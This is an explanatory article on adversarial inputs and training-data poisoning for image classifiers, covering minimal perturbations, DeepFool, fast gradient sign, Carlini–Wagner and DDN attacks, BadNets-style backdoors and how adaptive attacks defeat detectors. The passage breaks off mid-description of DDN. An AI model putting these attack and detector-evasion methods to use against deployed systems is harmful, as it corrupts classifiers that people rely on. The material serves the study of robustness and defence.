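# Measuring classifier robustness with computed perturbations, and finding and removing adversarial samples from training data

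## What is an adversarial sample, and what does the smallest fooling perturbation measure?

An adversarial sample is data that someone has made or altered to cause a machine-learning classifier to make mistakes. The term covers both adversarial inputs and poisoned samples. An adversarial input is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, changed slightly so that a trained classifier mislabels it. A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker inserts or alters so that the classifier learns something it should not. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces adversarial inputs against spam filters back to 2004 and the first known poisoning attack, on software that writes signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found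 how to use a neural network's gradients to produce adversarial inputs.

Researchers have tried to measure how easily a classifier errs by computing, for each input, the smallest change that alters the label the classifier assigns. They have also tried to identify adversarial samples among clean ones and remove them. Both efforts use the same few definitions.

### Scores, boundaries and norms

Take one image from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. It is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, so to a computer it is a list of 784 numbers, here running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Suppose it shows a 7. A classifier is a function that turns those 784 numbers into ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the predicted label. In symbols, with $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on input $x$, the prediction is

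$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

The raw scores from a neural network's last layer are called logits. The softmax function usually converts them into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing their order.

Suppose the image scores 9 for "7", 6 for "1" and less for every other digit. The image can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions, which is divided into regions belonging to the different digits. Changing its pixels a little at a time can lower the score for "7" and raise the score for "1" until the two are equal. The image is then on the decision boundary, the set of points at which the predicted label changes. The distance from the original image to the boundary depends on both the lead of 3 in the scores and how fast the scores change as the pixels change.

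To speak of "how far" one needs a way of measuring the size of a change, which is what a norm provides. Four are in common use. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the altered values (strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everybody calls it one). The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes, $\ell_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change. Here are two ways of altering the 7, measured in all four:

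| Change to the image | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.3, another by 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Every pixel by 0.02 | 784 | 15.68 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

The two perturbations have nearly the same Euclidean length, but the first is twenty times larger in $\ell_\infty$ and the second is 392 times larger in $\ell_0$. A statement about robustness therefore means little unless the norm is specified, and a good result in one norm may not carry over to another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model which withstands faint changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against changes concentrated in a few pixels.

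All four norms are imperfect proxies for what people care about, which is whether the altered image still looks like a 7. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred rather than computed tiny perturbations, and such changes can be large in all four norms.

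### Perturbed inputs and poisoned training data

An attacker using an adversarial input controls only what goes into a trained classifier and does not change the classifier itself. If the input is an image of a 7, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier labels it as any other digit, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier labels it as the digit the attacker chose.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, divides it by the attacker's aim into untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks. An untargeted attack, also called an availability attack, tries to make the model worse at everything. An attacker might flip labels, for example by marking many 7s as 1s. Attackers have also written spam full of words from legitimate mail, so that spam filters retrained on it start to block good messages. Vassilev and colleagues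 note that label flipping may need a large share of poisoned samples to work this way, and that the damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures.

A targeted poisoning attack is subtler. The attacker wants the model to classify one particular 7, or a handful, as a 1 and to classify everything else as usual. ("Targeted" here refers to the chosen victims, whereas for adversarial inputs it refers to a chosen wrong label.) Anyone who controls the training labels can do this by adding a few mislabelled copies, so research concentrates on clean-label poisons, whose labels still look correct to a person. One method starts with an image of a 1, correctly labelled "1", and alters it slightly until it is close to the chosen 7 in feature space, the space of vectors that an inner layer of the network assigns to inputs. A model that learns to classify the altered image as a 1 is then liable to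 classify the 7 as a 1 too.

A backdoor is a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned samples and that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger. In BadNets, the first such attack, published in 2017, the attacker stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. A backdoor can also be clean-label, since that term describes how the poisoned samples look rather than what the model learns from them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) sorts backdoors into dirty-label and clean-label families, while *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning.

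A backdoor's key measure is its attack success rate. Accuracy on clean test images is nearly useless for spotting a backdoor, since a competent attacker leaves it intact. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute the attack success rate by adding the trigger to test images from every class except the target class and counting the share that the model assigns to the target. They also define the poisoning ratio as the fraction of the training set that is poisoned, so 600 poisoned samples in a set of 60,000 give a ratio of 1%. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a recent comparison of label flipping with backdoors, argues for reporting the attack success rate beside clean accuracy, partly because backdoor results in earlier benchmarks had varied with the training procedure,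 the architecture and the dataset.

A detector built for one kind of adversarial sample may miss the others, partly because the available information differs. A detector for adversarial inputs to a trained model has only the unlabeled input and the network's response to go on. A filter for training data has labels and thousands of other examples to compare each one with, but perhaps no trustworthy model. The samples themselves also differ. An image of a 7 with a flipped label is a natural image, with nothing unusual in its pixels. A clean-label poison has the right label but slightly odd pixels. Samples with the same patch trigger share a pattern, which the other two kinds need not.

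*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) used an outlier filter to protect linear classifiers from poisoned training data. The filter removed "optimal" poisons, which the attacker computes to do the most damage possible to the learner, because they lay far from the genuine data. Flipped labels do less damage to an unprotected learner, but they were much harder to detect and became the more harmful attack once the filter was in place. Later work on larger models points the same way. Vassilev and colleagues report that sanitising the training data works better against poisons that make up a large fraction of it than against stealthy ones, and that two well-known filters failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

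A perturbed input can become poisoned data, because many systems keep learning from what they receive. Paudice and colleagues mention services that refine their models with users' feedback, and malware collections that come from honeypots (deliberately vulnerable machines) or from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a suspicious file and where labelling errors are frequent. If a deployed system mislabels a perturbed input and stores it with the wrong label for the next round of training, the input becomes a poisoned sample, whether or not the attacker intended this. Around 2016, attackers deliberately tried to shift Gmail's spam filter by sending it millions of emails. In another incident, somebody submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform until that family was misclassified. Public image datasets can also be poisoned, since an adversary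 with modest funds can gain control of a fraction of their contents.

### The smallest change, and what becomes of it in an average

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, gave the definition of a minimal perturbation that much later work builds on, along with an algorithm for estimating it. For a classifier $\hat{k}$ and an input $x$ it is the shortest $r$ that changes the predicted label, and its length is the robustness of the classifier at that point:

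$$\Delta(x;\hat{k}) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x).$$

Geometrically this is the distance from the image to the nearest piece of decision boundary. Any other norm can take the place of $\ell_2$.

This formula compares the new label with the classifier's original prediction, not with the true label. Scionis and colleagues instead require the perturbed input to be classified differently from its true label, so an image the model already gets wrong has a minimal perturbation of zero. Under the 2015 definition, the same image can have a large minimal perturbation, which counts as robustness even though the prediction is wrong.

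To get from single points to a whole classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the length of each estimated perturbation $\hat{r}(x)$ by the length of its image and averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\hat{\rho}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\|\hat{r}(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

The division makes images of different sizes roughly comparable. A digit drawn with 100 fully white pixels has length 10, so a perturbation of length 2 counts as 0.2, which is the average they reported for a small network on MNIST. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network tested on ImageNet photographs, the average was 0.0019, or about one five-hundredth of the image's length. GoogLeNet misclassified 31.3% of its test images, so nearly a third of the terms in that average measure the distance from one wrong answer to a different answer. These figures are for 2015 networks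 and a single algorithm that was not guaranteed to find the true minimum. Scionis and colleagues now take the smallest result from a pool of attacks, since different algorithms can return different distances for the same image.

An average also doesn't show how the distances are spread. Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same four images, which have equal length, and both classify all four correctly. The minimal perturbations have lengths 1, 1, 1 and 1 for the first classifier, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 for the second. The average relative robustness is identical, but an attacker limited to perturbations of length 0.5 can fool the second classifier on three of the four images and the first on none.

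Robust accuracy brings this out. It is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size $\varepsilon$, which people call the budget. Writing $\delta^\star(x)$ for the minimal perturbation in the true-label sense, it equals

$$\rho^\star(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\left[\|\delta^\star(x)\|_p > \varepsilon\right],$$

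where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary accuracy. Plot it against $\varepsilon$ and the result is the robustness–perturbation curve. In the four-image example the first classifier has a robust accuracy of 100% at a budget of 0.5 and the second 25%; at a budget of 2 the first has 0% and the second still 25%. The curves cross, and which classifier is "more robust" depends on where one looks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) already warned against reporting accuracy at a few chosen budgets for this sort of reason. Nor is the problem confined to toy examples: when Scionis and colleagues moved the $\ell_2$ budget away from the value that a popular leaderboard uses, 17 defences for CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) changed rank by five places or more.

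One set of minimal perturbations is enough to draw the whole curve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that one sorts the inputs by their distances and sweeps a threshold along the list. This suits a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A fixed-budget attack looks for any error within a preset size, and in its plain form it must be run again for every point on the curve. If the curve doesn't reach zero with an unlimited budget, the attack has a bug, because an attacker with no limit could at least swap the 7 for a real 1.

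An attack can overestimate the size of the smallest fooling perturbation but never underestimate it. Any perturbation that fools the model is at least as large as the smallest one, and a failed search does not prove that none exists. Measured distances are therefore upper bounds on the true distances, and a measured curve lies on or above the true curve. A high measurement may come from a robust model or from a weak attack. A lower bound requires a proof, which gives a certified radius, a distance within which the label cannot change (for some methods, only with a stated level of confidence).

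### Judging a detector, and the attacker it faces

A detector assigns each sample a suspicion score and flags those above some threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial samples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. If flagged samples are removed from a training set, the false positive rate is the share of clean data discarded. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random adversarial sample scores higher than a random clean one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

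AUROC is convenient, but it can overstate how useful a detector is because it gives weight to false positive rates too high for practical use. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that two early detectors could catch 70% of adversarial inputs on CIFAR-10 only at a false positive rate of 40%. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, such a detector flags 70 of them along with 3,960 clean inputs, so fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs are adversarial.

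All of these numbers also depend on what the attacker knew. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, a black-box attacker can do little more than send it inputs and read the outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Knowledge of the defence is separate from knowledge of the model. Carlini and Wagner's "zero-knowledge" adversary has full access to the classifier but doesn't know that a detector is in use. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence.

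One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined, by Grosse and colleagues, retrains the digit classifier with an eleventh class reserved for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of adversarial inputs from an attacker unaware of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the retrained network, so that each image had to land in a wrong digit class and stay out of the eleventh. They succeeded every time, and the average $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Designers of defences learned from this and began to test against adaptive attacks themselves, but this was not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, almost all of which had come with such tests. Often the original designers had reused an attack adapted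 to an earlier defence without reworking it for their own.

The same caution applies to poisoned data. In the experiment of Paudice and colleagues, the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the entire training set but chose the optimal poisons without considering whether a filter might detect them. An attacker who knew of the filter could require every poison to lie close to genuine examples, and the flipped labels in that experiment suggest how much harder such poisons are to catch.

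## How does DeepFool compute the smallest perturbation?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published the DeepFool algorithm along with their definition of the minimal perturbation. The smallest perturbation is easy to calculate when the decision boundary is flat. A neural network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates it as flat, steps to that approximation, and makes a new one from the point it reaches. It repeats this until the label changes, usually within three rounds.

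### A flat boundary

Suppose a classifier has two classes and a single score,

$$f(x) = w^\top x + c,$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each input value and $c$ is a constant. The classifier assigns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The score is zero on the boundary, and $w$ is perpendicular to it.

A perturbation $r$ that carries $x$ to the boundary must satisfy $w^\top (x+r) + c = 0$, or equivalently $w^\top r = -f(x)$. Plenty of perturbations do. But the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $|w^\top r| \le \|w\|_2 \|r\|_2$, so none of them can be shorter than $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$. A perturbation is exactly that short only if it is parallel to $w$, which leaves a single candidate:

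$$r_* = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

For example, suppose an input has two values, $a$ and $b$, and the classifier's score is $f = 3a + 4b - 10$. At the point (4, 2), the score is 10. The weights are (3, 4) and their squared length is 25, so the smallest perturbation is $-\frac{10}{25}(3, 4) = (-1.2, -1.6)$, which has length 2. It moves the point to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is zero, and a slightly longer step in the same direction flips the label.

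The best direction also changes with the norm. In $\ell_\infty$ only the largest single change counts, so if one value moves by $t$, the other can also move by $t$ without making the perturbation larger. Lowering both by $t$ lowers the score by $7t$, so the distance to the boundary is 10/7, or about 1.43. In $\ell_1$ the smallest perturbation puts the whole change into the value with the largest weight, lowering $b$ by 2.5 and leaving $a$ alone.

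### A curved boundary

For a general score $f$, DeepFool computes the gradient at the current point $x_i$, written $g_i$ here, and treats it as if it were the weight vector of a linear classifier. The step $r_i$ then follows from the same formula as before, and the next point is $x_i + r_i$:

$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|g_i\|_2^2}\, g_i.$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that this is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function, applied to a function with many inputs. The formula determines the size of each step, so the user doesn't have to tune it.

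For example, the boundary of $f = a^2 + b^2 - 1$ is a circle of radius 1. From the starting point (2, 0), the nearest boundary point is (1, 0), at distance 1. The score at the start is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so the first step has length 3/4 and ends at (1.25, 0). The next two steps end at $a = 1.025$ and $a = 1.0003$. The points approach the circle quickly but never cross it, so the label never changes. To cross the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. After three steps, this increases the perturbation's length from 0.9997 to 1.0197, which puts the final point just inside the circle.

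A search that starts inside the same circle has a different problem, because its first step can overshoot the boundary. At (0.5, 0) the score is −0.75 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first step has length 0.75 and ends at (1.25, 0). The label has changed there, so the search stops. The true distance to the boundary is 0.5, so the estimate is 50% too large, even before the multiplication by 1.02.

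### Many classes and other norms

With more than two classes, each rival label has its own boundary with the current label. If the scores are linear, the distance from $x$ to the boundary with class $k$ is the difference between the current label's score and the score of $k$, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. DeepFool computes this distance for each $k$ and moves $x$ toward the nearest boundary.

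The nearest boundary can belong to a class other than the runner-up. The image of a 7 in the earlier example scored 9 for "7" and 6 for "1". Suppose it also scores 5 for "2", and that the difference between the weight vectors has length 2 for "7" and "1" and length 4 for "7" and "2". The boundary with "1" is then (9 − 6)/2 = 1.5 away and the boundary with "2" is (9 − 5)/4 = 1 away, so the smallest perturbation changes the classifier's label from "7" to "2".

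For a neural network, each round goes as follows:

1. For every class $k$ other than the original label $\hat{k}$, compute the score difference $f'_k = f_k(x_i) - f_{\hat{k}}(x_i)$ and the gradient difference $w'_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{\hat{k}}(x_i)$.
2. Choose the class $l$ with the smallest value of $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$.
3. Add the step $\frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2} w'_l$ to the current point.
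4. Stop if the label has changed; otherwise start again from the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of the moves made in all rounds. The class in step 2 can change between rounds, so the search may start towards one label and end at another.

For $\ell_\infty$, step 2 divides by $\|w'_k\|_1$ instead, and step 3 becomes $\frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_1}\,\text{sign}(w'_l)$, which changes every input value by the same amount, as in the 10/7 example. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give similar formulas for other $\ell_p$ norms. None of these formulas keeps pixel values between black and white, because the definition of the minimal perturbation does not require it.

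### What the search can miss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the algorithm is greedy and not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation. At each round it takes the best step for the current approximation and never revisits earlier steps. For example, if the boundary is the ellipse $a^2 + 4b^2 = 4$ and the starting point is (2, 1), DeepFool reaches the boundary at roughly (1.73, 0.50), a distance of 0.566. The nearest point on the ellipse is roughly (1.66, 0.55), at a distance of 0.558. DeepFool misses it because its first and largest step follows the gradient at (2, 1), which points in a slightly different direction from the shortest path.

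In 2015, DeepFool's designers believed from experience that its perturbations were good approximations of the minimum. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), which one of those designers co-wrote, tested them on CIFAR-10 for two properties that a minimal perturbation must have. First, it must end on the boundary, so shrinking it even slightly should restore the original label. Most of DeepFool's perturbations still fooled the network after shrinking, and the fooling rate dropped sharply only at about 90% of their original length. The factor of 1.02 explains little of this excess, and the rest is probably the kind of overshoot that occurs from inside the circle. Second, a minimal perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, and many of DeepFool's did not.

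Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also proved that, for two classes, DeepFool converges to a point on the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient neither gets too small nor changes too abruptly. The proof does not show that this is the nearest point. Their own algorithm, which adds a step to correct the direction, reduced the median $\ell_2$ length of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 from 0.15 to 0.10 but needed about twice as many gradient computations (32 instead of 14). DeepFool is now best seen as a fast attack that gives a rather loose upper bound on the length of the smallest perturbation.

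### The 2015 comparison

DeepFool had two main competitors when it appeared. The older one came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a chosen wrong label $l$, it minimises

$$\lambda \|r\|_2 + \text{loss}(x + r,\, l)$$

while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The first term penalises long perturbations, and the second is small when the network assigns label $l$. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, describe the search over $\lambda$: one looks for the heaviest penalty at which the solution still gets the wrong label. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, that is, bowl-shaped with no false minima. For neural networks it is not, and since every value of $\lambda$ calls for a fresh optimisation, the method is slow.

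The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, is much cruder. It takes a single step,

$$r = \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where $J$ is the loss used in training, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the label. Every pixel moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the loss. In the terms used earlier, this is a fixed-budget attack.

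Goodfellow and colleagues derived it from an argument about why adversarial inputs exist. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs even if $\varepsilon$ stays the same. If the weights separating "7" from "1" have an average size of 0.2, changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.02 shifts the difference between the two scores by about 3.1, which is more than the lead of 3 in the earlier example. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

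For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the single step is the most damaging perturbation possible within its $\ell_\infty$ budget. Moving every pixel by 0.25 raised one such model's error rate at telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network, the step only approximates the most damaging perturbation, but at the same budget it made a network with "maxout" units misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the method was designed for speed, not to produce minimal perturbations.

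Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the three methods on six networks. The table gives the average relative $\ell_2$ length of the perturbations, with the time needed per image in brackets.

| Network and dataset | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 (50 ms) | 0.39 (10 ms) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
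| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (220 ms) | 0.13 (50 ms) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not run |

The ImageNet times come from a graphics card and the others from a 2015 laptop without one. DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than the penalty method in a small fraction of the time, and this made ImageNet practical. The perturbations there were about 370 and 530 times shorter than the images. (The 2015 text rounds this to 1,000 times and the 2017 review to 100.)

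In $\ell_2$, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations were about 3.5 to 25 times as large as DeepFool's, partly because of how the two methods were compared. The fast gradient sign method used one $\varepsilon$ per network, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images, so the easy images got a much larger perturbation than they needed. Its step is also designed for $\ell_\infty$. It changes all $n$ pixels by the same amount, so its $\ell_2$ length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on an MNIST digit, that length is 7, while the digit itself may have a length of only about 10. Measured in $\ell_\infty$, with DeepFool's $\ell_\infty$ version, the gap on the four smaller networks shrank to about two to three times, though DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller in every comparison.

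The penalty method also had a harder task, because it had to reach a label chosen in advance and keep the pixel values in range. The 4% lead on Network in Network is too small to conclude much from.

DeepFool is fast enough to measure thousands of distances, so researchers began to use it to study how networks learn. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues ran it after every pass through the training data on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded. The average distance to the boundary jumped after the first pass and then drifted down, even while test error was still falling. Images that the network got wrong were closer to the boundary on average than images it got right. The distances are upper bounds,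 so the downward drift could in principle mean that DeepFool's estimates became tighter during training, although the same pattern appeared across several datasets and architectures.

### Training on the perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried to make networks more robust by training them on adversarial inputs. They trained copies of each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes, with the learning rate halved. They trained one copy only on images perturbed by DeepFool, another only on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and a third on the original images.

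Training with DeepFool's perturbations increased the average minimal perturbation by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% for Network in Network, and slightly reduced test error on all four networks. Training with the fast gradient sign method's perturbations sometimes reduced robustness and always raised test error, from 1% to 4.4% for LeNet on MNIST and from 11.5% to 21.2% for Network in Network.

They suspected that the images in the second group were perturbed too much. A large enough change can make a 1 look like a real 7, and a network that trains on it with the label "1" learns something false. To check, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training, and the gain in robustness shrank as the factor grew.

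Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier reported the opposite result for their own method, which cut a maxout network's test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84% when used in training. But they had mixed clean and perturbed images throughout training, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used perturbed images alone in a short extra phase. The failure in the 2015 experiment is therefore evidence against using perturbed images that way, but it is little evidence about adversarial training in general.

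Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues again trained Network in Network on fast gradient sign perturbations, this time with the learning rate cut by 90%, and measured its robustness with both attacks. Robustness measured with DeepFool dropped after the first extra pass and later rose modestly. When they used the fast gradient sign method to measure it, there was no drop and the later gain was much larger.

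This is probably because the network was learning to withstand the exact step the crude attack takes. Once that step stops working, the attack needs a larger $\varepsilon$ and gives a larger distance, even if the boundary is as close as before in some other direction. Both attacks give upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, and here one bound rose much faster than the other.

The same objection applies to the main result, since DeepFool was also used to evaluate the networks trained on its perturbations. Mickisch and colleagues note that adversarial training tends to overfit to particular attacks. Some of the 40% to 50% gain may come from overfitting to DeepFool, and an independent attack would have been a better test.

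### Why random noise must be so much larger

Although the boundary is so close, networks cope well with random noise, even when an adversarial perturbation of the same size would easily change the label. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2017) explained why for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*.

Only movement along $w$ changes a linear classifier's score. The smallest adversarial perturbation lies entirely along $w$, while a random one is spread across all $d$ dimensions. The squares of the $d$ components of a random direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the component along $w$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. To move an image a distance $\Delta$ towards the boundary, random noise must therefore have a length of roughly $\sqrt{d}\,\Delta$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so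 the noise must be about 55 times as long as the adversarial perturbation.

This 55 is an order of magnitude, since the exact factor depends on how often the noise has to succeed. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it. At 55 times the adversarial length, about one random perturbation in six crosses. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for noise that flips the label with probability $\alpha$ (below 1/12), the factor lies between

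$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\alpha)}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(12\alpha)^{1/d}}}.$$

For $\alpha$ = 1% and $d$ = 3,072 this works out at between 17 and 38.

Their measurements agree well with this. They trained a linear classifier to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with every image scaled to length 1. The average adversarial perturbation had length 0.04, while random noise had to have length 0.94, about 23 times as long, to flip 1% of the labels. On MNIST 4s and 5s, which have only 784 values per image, the lengths were 0.08 and 0.97, a factor of 12. Classifiers with quadratic and cubic boundaries showed a similar gap.

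*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result from linear classifiers to those with curved boundaries, such as neural networks. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, extends it to other kinds of noise and reports that the predictions hold for deep image classifiers. The 2016 analysis also covers an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, for whom the factor falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker who can combine 100 random directions needs a perturbation only about 5.5 times the minimum.

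Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial inputs in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST digits with random noise of up to 0.25 added to each pixel. These networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of fast gradient sign inputs, about as many as networks trained without noise. Training on adversarial inputs reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

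## How do newer attacks find smaller perturbations?

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, even if the perturbation has overshot the boundary or taken an indirect route to it. Most newer attacks keep searching for a shorter perturbation and return the shortest one they found that fools the network. They have to produce a wrong label while keeping the perturbation small, and a step that helps with one often makes the other worse.

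### Size plus a weighted error: Carlini–Wagner

The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* descends from the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues, which also minimises a weighted sum of size and error. Carlini and Wagner kept the sum but changed the error term. For a target label $t$, their $\ell_2$ attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\, -\kappa\right),$$

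where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $c$ is the weight. The error term is the lead of the strongest other class over the target, so it reaches zero when the target catches up. The constant $\kappa$ is normally 0, and a larger value forces the network to be more confident in the wrong label.

The linear classifier from the previous section shows how the weight $c$ affects the search. At the point (4, 2), the score was 10 and the boundary was 2 away. Let the error term be the score, or zero if the score is negative. Moving a distance $s$ straight towards the boundary lowers the score by $5s$, so the sum is $s^2 + c(10 - 5s)$, which is smallest at $s = 2.5c$. With $c = 0.4$, the search stops at a distance of 1, halfway to the boundary, and the label stays the same. The search reaches the boundary only if $c$ is at least 0.8.

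On a real network, the weight can also be too large. The first steps then move towards the wrong label with little constraint on length, and the search ends with a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest weight that works. In their comparison of error terms, they tried 20 weights per image, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each. On MNIST, the smallest working weight gave a perturbation within 5% of the best from any weight in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

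Of seven error terms tested, the best gave perturbations about a third as long as the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the most common choice in earlier attacks. A trained network is nearly certain about a clean image, so the gradient of this loss averages about one millionth near that image, compared with one half at the closest adversarial input. No single weight on the loss works well at both points. Logits change roughly linearly between the two images, so an error term based on them can use one weight throughout.

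The attack also keeps pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), which DeepFool does not. It writes each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$ and searches over $w_i$, since every value of $w_i$ gives a valid pixel.

Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_0$ attack runs their $\ell_2$ attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel whose change contributes least to the wrong label, until the $\ell_2$ attack can no longer fool the network. Their $\ell_\infty$ attack penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. Penalising only the largest change makes the search oscillate, because that penalty affects only one pixel at a time.

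### Separating direction from length: DDN and FMN

The search over weights is expensive, and the right weight differs greatly from image to image. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best weights for MNIST digits ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. Their attack, DDN, has no weight at all. It has an allowed length $\varepsilon$, which starts at 1, and it repeats three operations:

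1. Move the perturbation in the direction that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct label. A schedule sets the length of this step, whatever the size of the gradient.
2. If the previous image fooled the network, shrink $\varepsilon$ by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ and clip any pixel that has left the valid range.

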